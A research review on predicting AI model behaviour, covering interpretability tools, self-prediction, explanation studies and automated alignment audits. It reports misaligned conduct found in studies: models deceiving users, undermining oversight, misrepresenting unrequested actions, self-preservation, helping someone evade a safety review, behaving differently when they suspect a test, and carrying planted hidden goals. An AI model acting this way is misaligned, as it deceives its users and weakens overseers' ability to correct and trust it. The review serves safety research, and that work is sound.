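So far, people have had to use their own judgement to decide what sort of character would give a certain answer. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), which announces work by Chen and colleagues, describes a way to measure something similar. Given a trait and its description, an automated procedure writes prompts that bring the trait out and prompts that suppress it. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases. Adding the "evil" vector made the model talk about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user.

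To forecast the effect of a training example, the researchers compare the example's answer *y* with the answer *y*₀ that the model would have given to the same prompt *x*. If a(*x*, *y*) is the average activation over an answer and **v** is the persona vector, scaled to length 1, the forecast shift is

Δ = (a(*x*, *y*) − a(*x*, *y*₀)) · **v**

A positive value means the example would pull the model towards the trait. The average over a dataset gives a forecast for the whole dataset before any training.

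Chen and colleagues first tested the forecasts on datasets they had made to produce bad traits. One contained wrong answers to mathematics problems, and training on it unexpectedly made models more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to make things up. The forecasts predicted well which dataset would produce which trait. The researchers then trained models on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, using those with the highest forecasts for a trait, those with the lowest, or a random selection. Models trained on the highest-forecast conversations showed the trait most, and those trained on the lowest typically showed it less than those trained on the random selection.

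These conversations were not used to build the vectors, so this is a test on new training data, and it had a sensible comparison. The pattern persisted after another language model had removed the conversations that openly displayed the trait, so the vectors detected something that a reader would miss. The examples they flagged for sycophancy included requests for romantic role-play, and answers to vague questions were found to encourage a model to make things up.

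An overseer would need more than this. The test compared extremes, but two candidate datasets will often differ by much less. The forecasts can be used to rank datasets by how much of a trait they will produce, but not to estimate how often the trained model will show it. The work also used two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Someone had to name each trait beforehand, so the method would not have helped with a change that nobody had thought to measure.

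### Distance from the Assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a single description that covers all characters. They had three open models play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role and found the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the largest difference was between roles like the ordinary Assistant, such as consultant or reviewer, and roles unlike it, such as bard or leviathan. They defined the Assistant axis as the model's average activation when answering as itself minus its average across the other roles.

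Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis predicts misbehaviour. They had a model play a role and answer a harmless question, measured its position on the axis, and then made a harmful request. They used 2,750 opening turns and paired each with 440 harmful requests. The position after the first turn correlated with the share of harmful responses in the second at between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the model. These correlations are strong by the standards of research on human traits, but they leave at least 73% of the variation unexplained.

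Angels and demons lie about equally far from the Assistant on the axis, but the model complies with harmful requests more often as a demon. A forecaster could predict this difference from the roles' names but not from their positions on the axis. The axis is more informative near the Assistant, the model's usual character, where the model very rarely gave harmful responses. A position there is therefore a fairly good sign that the model will behave safely, while a position far away leaves its behavior uncertain.

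Lu and colleagues also tested which conversations move a model along the axis, using other language models to play users in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Conversations about code and writing kept the models near the Assistant, while those in which a user confided emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature moved them away. The content of a user's message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's position in its next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. The position therefore depends mostly on what the user has just written, so someone could estimate it without looking inside the model.

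None of these conversations were used to build the axis, which makes this a better test than most. But the relationships are loose, so a forecaster who predicted the position from the message, and then the chance of harm from the position, would lose accuracy at both steps.

The axis has done more as a means of control. The researchers set a minimum value τ for the activations' position along it and applied

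**h** ← **h** − **v** · min(**h** · **v** − τ, 0)

where **h** is the activations at one layer and **v** is the axis. If τ is 5 and the current position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2**v** and raises the position to 5. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes. Applied at several layers, this cut harmful responses to prompts that assign the model a villainous role by nearly 60% without making the model less capable. The researchers had picked the layers and the threshold using the same prompts, though, so the effect on fresh ones may be somewhat smaller. They also found that it prevented harmful replies in a few longer conversations, including one in which the unmodified model had encouraged a user's thoughts of suicide.

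### Training a second model to read activations

The persona vectors and the Assistant axis each measure something researchers chose in advance. An activation oracle, by contrast, is a language model trained to answer, in ordinary words, any question about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) inserted the activations into the oracle's prompt at the positions of placeholder tokens and followed them with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds of task: answering questions about instructions the other model had received, making yes-or-no judgements about a text, and reconstructing the words just before or after those the activations came from.

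They then tested the oracles on tasks that differed considerably from the training. One used 20 models that other researchers had fine-tuned to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle had never handled activations from a fine-tuned model, and the word appeared nowhere in the text. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. In another task, a model followed coded instructions while keeping them secret, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used activations. They also compared the oracles with much simpler methods, such as having the model itself continue a message beginning "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat the best of these on two of the three secret-keeping tasks.

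Few other tools for reading activations have been tested on tasks so unlike their training. But the oracle recovers information the model contains or behaviour it was trained to produce, and predicting behaviour in a new situation requires a further inference. Sometimes that inference is straightforward. In another test, the researchers gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, recorded on an innocuous prompt, and the oracle could identify that the training had involved risky financial advice. An overseer who learned this would expect bad advice about investments. The overseer would still not know whether the model would also encourage self-harm, and most of the models in that test did not become broadly misaligned.

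Oracles are also hard to evaluate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text. An overseer would then learn only what a careful reader of the conversation could work out. Tests in which the text does not contain the answer, like the one with secret words, reduce this problem, but they cover a small share of the questions an overseer would want to ask.

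*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) builds forecasting into training. An encoder compresses a model's activations on a passage into a few active concepts out of a large set, and a decoder predicts the following text from those concepts. Training a sparse autoencoder, by comparison, does not favour concepts that help predict the following text. The decoder's predictions of web text improved steadily during training, so the concepts must carry useful information about what follows. But success at predicting the next few words of a web page doesn't establish that the method can predict the tenth action of an agent with access to a bank account.

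### Words a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, proposes that a language model does its deliberate reasoning with a small set of concepts that it is ready to put into words, while most of its processing is automatic. The paper compares this larger structure to a neuroscience theory in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, but it takes no position on whether models have experiences.

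The researchers find these concepts by measuring how a small change to the activations at one layer would alter the network's final activations at the same token or a later one. If **h**_ℓ,t is the activations at layer ℓ and token *t*, they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂**h**_final,t′ / ∂**h**_ℓ,t over all *t*′ ≥ *t*

with the average taken over a thousand prompts. Multiplying a set of activations by J_ℓ, and converting the result to token scores as the network does at its last layer, gives a ranked list of words that such activations tend to make the model say at some point. Averaging over many prompts matters because it separates what the model is generally ready to say from what it happens to be saying. The J-space consists of the activations that one can build by adding together a few of the directions for these words.

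When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests it included "fake" and "fictional", and removing those concepts made the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. This suggests how a model with evaluation awareness might behave if it believed the situation was real. But a model with some of its activations removed may not behave like an intact one, so that forecast would need checking in a realistic setting.

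Anthropic reports that a model with its J-space suppressed could still write fluently and recall simple facts, but did badly at more complex reasoning. The account also led to a prediction that would have been hard to make without it. If a model reasons silently with the same concepts it would use in speech, changing what it would say when interrupted should also change how it behaves without an interruption. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same contexts without an interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly.

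The persona view could also explain this result, because a character who talks about honesty when asked is more likely to be honest. But the researchers also found that removing the newly implanted concepts from the J-space largely undid the improvement, which the workspace account specifically predicts. They tested how a new kind of training affects average behaviour, not whether the list of words can be used to forecast behaviour in a single unfamiliar situation. The list also has gaps, because the basic method finds only concepts that fit in one token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the network.

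### Judging interpretations by their forecasts

Several groups argued in 2026 that researchers should judge accounts of a network's insides by what they predict. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers describe models in great detail after training but rarely predict beforehand what a model will do. They consider a model's error in predicting text a notable exception, because developers can forecast it from the model's size and computing budget. They cite Darwin as an example of how to do better. He saw an orchid with a nectar tube nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue to match. Others found the moth more than four decades later.

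Lee and colleagues ask that claims about a network be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In their view, researchers should be able to study a model on ordinary inputs and then list the inputs it will handle badly. Gurnee and colleagues did this for one marker in one task.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contest that would score predictions of a model's behaviour. Entrants receive a difficult mathematics problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem. They must predict whether the model will still answer correctly after the change. In a geometry problem, for example, the organisers can change the lengths of a triangle's sides and calculate the new answer automatically, so they can create as many variants as they like. They plan about 1,200 cases for training and 240 for the final test, with half of the problems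 never published before.

Their first results used a sample of cases where guessing would be right half the time. A probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time, give or take 7.5 points, so it may have been no better than guessing. A method that used signs of the model's uncertainty while it reasoned was right 69% of the time. Because the contest allows evidence from behaviour as well as from activations, it could show whether looking inside the model adds anything to behavioural evidence.

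Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks that studying a network's insides is excellent for qualitative insight, including insight that nobody expected, but "weak at being complete or precise". It has therefore moved away from trying to prove that a model is safe and towards explaining particular incidents. If a model puts a security flaw into monitoring code, for instance, researchers can look for evidence that it was scheming or that it was confused. This doesn't require a full account of the network. It can also help with forecasting, because "it was confused by the file names" and "it wanted to disable the monitor" imply different behaviour next time, and an overseer can set up a case in which the two explanations predict different actions.

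The team also warns that most methods examine a single pass through the network. Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they act, so the cause of an action may be spread over a long text. Some researchers now study whole sentences instead. They cut the reasoning off just before a sentence and let the model continue a hundred times, then do the same from just after the sentence. If the agent deletes a backup in 30 of the first hundred runs and 80 of the second, the sentence made deletion much more likely. This method estimates the probability of an outcome at each point in the reasoning and doesn't require interpreting activations, but it works only for a situation that the model has already begun to reason about.

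## Forecasting tests: can people, other models or the model itself predict what it will do?

The AIMO contest plans to score descriptions of a network by how well they predict the network's answers. Researchers can score forecasts by ordinary users, other models or the model itself in the same way. People already make such forecasts informally. For example, a manager who sees a model summarise three reports well may trust it to answer customers' emails.

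### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern behind such decisions the human generalization function. It is the probability a person gives to a model answering one question correctly after seeing its answer to another. In their survey, people judged how likely a language model was to get a question right, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 public test tasks.

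People did not revise their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, is little evidence of skill at arithmetic, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to recognise such pairs from the text. It ranked a pair that changed people's beliefs above one that didn't 81% of the time, compared with 60% when using only whether the earlier answer was right. People therefore generalise in a fairly regular way.

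People can generalize about models in consistent ways and still make bad forecasts. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user might correctly give the first model only arithmetic, but wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics. If the user then gives the second model equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it fails on a third of them, while the less capable model never fails. Real models have similar gaps. Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, solved an economics problem but failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football match but not in an almost identical one.

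To compare eight models, the researchers scored people's estimated beliefs *b* against the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong:

score = *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

They averaged this over pairs of questions and divided by the highest possible average. The number α sets how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to distrust a right one. GPT-4 scored highest with α = 1, at 0.569. With α = 99, which suits a user who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392.

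Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, but the gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small and comes from 500 sampled pairs and BERT's estimates of what people would believe. I find the low scores for all eight models more worrying. At α = 99, almost all the weight is on questions the model got wrong, so a score of about 0.38 means that people gave the model roughly a 62% chance of getting those questions right. If GPT-4 answered 80% of the questions correctly, its two scores imply that people gave it about the same chance on the questions it got right, so they could hardly tell its successes from its failures.

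### Easy for people, hard for models

In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared what people find difficult with what several families of models get wrong. On average, questions that were easier for people were also easier for the models. But users could not rely on the larger models, which had more training to follow instructions, even for the easiest questions. These models also tended to give plausible wrong answers instead of declining to answer. In a press release on AlphaGalileo, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert adds that users cannot be expected to catch the errors, because people rely on models too much and miss mistakes at every level of difficulty.

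These failures matter because we tend to judge AI systems the way we judge people. An employer who sees a candidate solve a hard calculus problem assumes she can also add fractions. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI agent's abilities to rise and fall together, and still expect this after seeing evidence against it.

Models also generalise differently from people when they meet new words. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people who met an invented verb in active sentences could handle it in passive ones even without evidence of its meaning. Language models did consistently worse on the passive sentences. Researchers, like users, can wrongly expect models to generalise as people do. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that when a model's answers match people's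 in one experiment, researchers tend to expect a match in related experiments. It cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared models' predictions with people's on new scenarios.

Much of this evidence concerns models from 2024 or earlier. Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures in models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these are anecdotes about models that are now old too. People may also be learning to predict AI errors better. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people use an AI tool to make either easier or harder diagrams, and planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of its output. People used the tool less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not put them off significantly more than errors on hard ones. If they had judged the tool as they would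 a human illustrator, the easy errors should have alarmed them more. Perhaps users now expect AI systems to be uneven, or perhaps the two sets of diagrams were too similar. The experiment measured how much people used the tool and did not test whether their forecasts have improved.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

A model can also explain its answers, which might give a forecaster more to go on. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested this by measuring counterfactual simulatability, which is how well a reader of an explanation can predict the model's answers to changed questions. One of their examples shows the steps:

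1. The researchers ask GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca. It answers yes, and explains that bacon is pork and that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, do not commonly eat pork.
2. A language model writes related questions that the explanation should help to answer, such as whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca.
3. A reader predicts GPT-4's answer from the explanation. Here the reader predicts yes. If the explanation implies no answer either way, the researchers leave the question out.
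4. GPT-4 answers the new question, and the researchers compare its answer with the prediction. It answers no, so the prediction was wrong.

An explanation's precision is the share of correct predictions among the new questions it bears on. If it bears on six of ten new questions and the reader predicts five of those six answers correctly, its precision is 83%. Chen and colleagues also measure generality, since an explanation that helps only with near copies of the original question is not very useful. Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between the questions that the explanation bears on.

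Precision was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions with two possible answers. Explanations that people found more factual and coherent were no more precise, so training a model to give explanations that people like may not make the model easier to predict. For example, GPT-4's account of Moroccan eating habits was sensible but misled the reader about what GPT-4 would do.

The 80% has no baseline to compare it with, so later studies have had forecasters predict both with and without the explanation.

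### How much explanations add

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers with and without the model's explanations. Their accuracy was 61.4% without the explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance, given about 700 predictions in each condition. Their average confidence, however, rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

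Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Details that sounded relevant misled some readers. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and one reader inferred from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. People did worst when the new question reversed an assumption in the original. They were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

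Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, got better results with newer models. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted each model's judgement on a similar case that differed in at most two details, such as the patient's age and type of chest pain. If A₀ is their accuracy when they see only the earlier answer and A₁ is their accuracy when they also see the explanation, the gain is

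G = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

This is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, it provides 10 of the possible 30 percentage points, or a third. The 18 models' explanations improved accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which was 11% to 36.5% of the possible improvement.

This probably went better than Hong and Roth's experiment partly because a criterion for diagnosing one patient applies directly to the next. The forecasters were also models rather than people, and models may make better use of an explanation. Hong and Roth found larger gains when language models made the predictions.

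The explanations were useful on average, but between 5% and 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five forecasters to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving it into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men, so a forecaster who believed the stated principle would have predicted the second case wrongly.

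The gain also varied by subject, from 42.8% of the possible improvement for predicting diabetes to 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Of the seven subjects, moral dilemmas are the closest to the behavior an overseer worries about, so the average across subjects probably overstates how useful explanations are for oversight.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanation contains special knowledge by replacing it with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, this reduced the gain from 35.9% to 31.7%. The model's own explanation was better in all five families they tested, but the substitute provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a plausible reason for the answer, which a different model could supply.

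### Explaining surprises in real conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses, mostly to prompts from real users. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named "max" and "min". The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and then adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a value from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two numbers "a" and "b", it misstated the range in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names seem to have caused the error.

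An automated investigator repeated this process for thousands of surprising responses, typically running 5 to 15 experiments on each. The researchers turned the results into claims that a given edit to the prompt would change a given behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, then read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true.

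The researchers also let Opus 4.8 use tools that read the other model's activations, including sparse autoencoders and the activation oracles described earlier. None of the tools improved its forecasts or those of models from OpenAI and Google. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. One tool describes activations in words, and its descriptions included an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit had changed the behaviour. Lists of active concepts also fail to show such links, as described earlier.

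Such tools did better with the secret-keeping models described earlier, because a secret word stands out in the activations when it appears nowhere in the conversation. Here the forecaster could already see the names "max" and "min" but needed to know what effect they had.

Karvonen and colleagues used the results of such experiments to train two models to predict whether edits would change the models' own behaviour. Both improved on new cases, including conversations from an automated tool that probes models for misconduct. They also got better at predicting whether removing a hint from a question would change their answer, which they had not been trained to do. But on the new cases they did about as well as Opus 4.8, which had no such training and was predicting another model's behaviour. When the models were trained to give open-ended explanations of their behaviour, the explanations helped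 weak forecasters but misled strong ones with confident details that were often wrong.

### Does a model know itself best?

A model might be able to predict its own behaviour better than any outsider can, because it has access to its own workings. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking models to predict simple properties of their response to a prompt, such as its second character, whether it would be an even number, or whether it would favour gaining wealth. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers checked each prediction by giving the model the prompt separately.

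Without training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If a model learns about itself only from examples, the second model should predict the first model just as well. The table gives accuracy on kinds of prompt left out of the training, except for the last row, which comes from a separate test of whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user.

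| What the models predicted | The model itself | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of Llama 3.1 70B's answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Properties of GPT-4o's answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |
| Whether Llama would give way to a user | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

The first two rows are evidence of self-knowledge, and GPT-4o still predicted Llama less accurately than Llama predicted itself when given more examples of Llama's behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without any new training in predicting itself, GPT-4o made predictions that matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Self-predictions that change with a model's behaviour would be useful to an overseer, because an outsider's record of a model goes out of date whenever the developer retrains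 it.

However, the advantage disappeared for sycophancy, which matters more for oversight than the other behaviours in the table. The models also did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting properties of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally working out its answer and then identifying the property in question. That could work for a one-word answer but not for a story, which the model can't work out in full before writing it. If they are right, this method will not predict an agent's two-hundredth action either.

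### Self-knowledge or resemblance

Other researchers dispute whether even the successes show self-knowledge. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models differ in their training data and in how they generalise, so one may predict itself better than the other can without introspecting. The paper tested models without extra training, comparing their answers about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities they gave to sentences. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'.

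*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related objection. Models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and every model is most similar to itself. On this view, Llama predicts itself well for the same reason that people predict their twins well. The paper's interpretation is that a model does have privileged access to the abstractions it has learned, but this access doesn't require awareness of its own processing.

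Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with two small models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the models' claims about edited prompts. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other learned to predict itself. They note that a different group found an advantage for self-prediction when models judged the effect of a hint. Mayne and colleagues also found a small advantage for a model's own explanations, so the evidence is mixed.

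*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that a model's accurate self-reports may come from stored facts. Researchers trained models to make choices using randomly assigned preferences, and the models could then report those preferences in a separate conversation. The models may have monitored their own decisions, or training may have taught them a fact about themselves. An overseer could use either kind of report, but one based on a stored fact might stay the same after later training changes the behaviour.

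I think these disputes matter less for oversight than whether a model predicts itself better than a capable outside model does. GPT-4o predicted Llama's sycophancy as well as Llama did, and Opus 4.8 did about as well as models trained to predict themselves. An outside model is also safer to rely on if the model being examined might have a reason to misreport its behaviour.

### Small changes and mild behaviour

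Most of these forecasts concern situations close to ones the forecaster has already seen. Mayne and colleagues changed at most two details of a case. Binder and colleagues used new kinds of prompt but asked about the same properties as in training. Their models did not consistently improve on tests of self-knowledge that were less like the training tasks. Results can also change sharply between settings. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that produced a gain of 35 percentage points in tests with planted hints but only 2 on more general questions.

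The cases in *Would this change your answer?* are more varied, and a few are disturbing. One model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review because its instructions were to be "direct, honest, and bold". The forecaster, however, only had to judge an edit that the investigator had already thought of. The researchers also removed cases in which behaviour changed for no apparent reason, such as when a small edit to a prompt changed the name of a story's heroine. They wanted to test explanations on behaviour with a coherent cause, but an overseer also has to deal with erratic behaviour.

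The researchers sampled only 30 responses to each prompt, so rare misconduct would hardly ever appear in such a dataset. The models also had no evident reason to mislead anyone about a diabetes diagnosis or the second letter of a word. Mayne and colleagues say it is unknown whether explanations that help in harmless settings would still help if a model were trying to hide its reasoning.

These tests also need a known outcome, so researchers use situations they can safely run, where nobody needs a forecast. Karvonen and colleagues defend the tests as a substitute for cases that nobody can check, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. They argue that if a method fails on the easier cases, there is little reason to trust it on the harder ones, though success would not establish that it works there.

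## Searching for the situations in which a system would be dangerous

In the forecasting tests, forecasters always received the situation and only had to predict what the model would do in it. An overseer also has to start from a harm, such as a coding agent planting a security flaw, and search for the situations in which the model would cause it.

### Eliciting bad contexts

Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025), in *Eliciting bad contexts*, describe this as a search for a piece of text. An agent behaves well in some context A, but in some sense it "knows" of a related context B in which it would lie or ignore a security bug. They want a method for finding B from A. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has put the problem on its research agenda. Its *Interpretability* frames the question as whether a system contains enough information to construct the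 contexts in which it might behave maliciously.

A model could contain this information before it has misbehaved. For example, a model might give the answers its trainers want because it expects to be free to answer differently later. Its present behaviour would then depend on some representation of that later situation, so an honest version of the model could describe that situation.

A method for finding bad contexts would have several uses. Developers who use one model to monitor another could search for inputs that make the monitor miss an attack. The method could also improve debate, a training scheme in which models argue opposite sides of a question. The debaters might all avoid a counterargument that would change who wins, so training would never reward it, but the method could supply it. AISI is also interested in using such a method to produce training data. If developers could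 generate situations that closely resemble real use, they could train the model on them before release, and it would then meet fewer new situations.

Irving and colleagues think finding a dangerous context may be easier than getting a model to reveal everything it knows, because they assume that somebody can recognise one from the model's output. Finding the context presumably requires access to the network's activations, but checking it doesn't. One idea is to identify a direction in the activations linked to the bad behaviour, then search many ordinary texts for ones that raise the activation along it. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2025 that none of the approaches worked yet. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues have since published *ContextBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that modify a context to activate a chosen feature or bring out a chosen behaviour.

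The problem is also hard to define. A jailbreak is an input designed to get past a model's safeguards. One commenter on the proposal argued that enough optimisation can make any language model say almost anything. If so, every model would behave badly in some contexts, including models with no bad intentions. The reply was that an AI system can still be unlikely to misbehave "of its own accord" when nobody is attacking it. That seems right, but nobody in the discussion had a definition that would separate this kind of misbehaviour from the kind an attacker causes.

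### Audits run by another model

Without a method for reading bad contexts out of a model, researchers have to guess at situations and try them. Language models now do much of this work. The first of Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) tools for automated audits, after which the announcement is named, works as follows:

1. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario. In one example, a hospital's AI system reads a memo that says administrators shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments, and the system has the means to switch off their monitoring.
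2. An auditor model turns the description into a simulated environment. It writes the target model's instructions, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target uses.
3. The auditor talks to the target over many turns. If one approach leads nowhere, it can return to an earlier point and try another.
4. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user. The researcher reads the highest-scoring transcripts and revises the scenarios.

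Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight, help with misuse, and models reporting their employers to outsiders. To study the reporting, the researchers gave a model a routine job, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. They then changed one detail at a time. Models were much more likely to contact outsiders when working autonomously than when they had a user to report to, and less likely when the company's leaders seemed uninvolved in the wrongdoing.

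These results form an if-then description, like the profiles of the children at camp, that an overseer could use to decide which deployments to worry about. But some models also tried to expose a company for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic concludes that the models respond partly to how the story is structured. Someone who had described the models as "concerned about serious harm" would not have thought to test them with clean water.

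Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a later version with 181 scenarios. In these, xAI's Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had asked for and misrepresented them when questioned. The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI did better than their predecessors on most scales. The scores can be used to rank models but not as failure rates, because they depend on how many of the scenarios could plausibly bring out the behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary.

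Petri looks for many kinds of misbehaviour, while Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures one kind in depth. The researcher describes a behaviour, and the evaluating model works out what would count as an instance, writes scenarios, runs them and grades the results. Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model on each behaviour. They suggest using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is.

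*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an independent non-profit has taken over Petri and that Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Petri's current version incorporates Bloom and, according to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, can also test a model with the instructions and surrounding software it has in real use. *Bloom Wilt* describes a method built on Bloom in which a single setting controls the trade-off between how plausible a scenario is and how well it brings out the behaviour.

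### Can the judge and the auditor be trusted?

An automated audit is only as reliable as the models that run it. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, matched the human scores most closely, with a correlation of 0.86. The next best model had a correlation of 0.75. Opus 4.1 had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying Opus 4.1's mistakes.

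They also told models to behave in ten odd ways, such as flattering the user or becoming steadily more excited during a conversation, and checked whether Bloom could tell these models from unaltered ones. Bloom succeeded for nine of the ten behaviors. The exception was self-promotion, which the unaltered model did about as often.

Petri's judges were less uniform. When a judge scored the same transcripts twice, its two sets of scores correlated at about 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 scored three OpenAI models, including itself, more favorably than other judges did. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to give the lowest or highest possible score, and it scored worrying transcripts too low.

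Even with a good judge, an audit can miss a behaviour if the auditor is bad. When Gupta and colleagues had four different models act out the same scenarios as auditors, the results varied substantially. For the model that was supposed to become more excited, GPT-5 produced a gap of only one point on a ten-point scale between the altered and unaltered versions, while the other auditors produced a gap of about six. An overseer who used only GPT-5 could have concluded that the behaviour was barely there.

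The auditors also imitate users poorly. Anthropic found that the auditors' messages contained 5.8 times as many questions as those of real people and used the word "curious" 233 times as often. A target model could detect from such differences that it is being tested.

### Games with a planted secret

Nobody knows how many dangerous behaviours an ordinary model has, so nobody can say what share of them an audit finds. Researchers address this problem with auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another tries to identify it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues set up such a game using a model with a hidden goal.

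*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes how Anthropic researchers later gave this game to an AI investigator that could talk to the model and analyse data. A course website's summary of the paper says the investigator succeeded 13% of the time under standard settings. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that another of the researchers' agents, which searched broadly for troubling behaviour, found seven of ten planted quirks. It struggled with subtle quirks, such as deliberately doing poor research, and with ones that rarely appear.

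To test more than one model with one secret, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models for *AuditBench*, with 14 hidden behaviours between them, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained half of the models on conversations in which the assistant behaves that way, and the other half on documents that describe an assistant doing so. Many of the models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers then trained them not to, using two methods of different strength.

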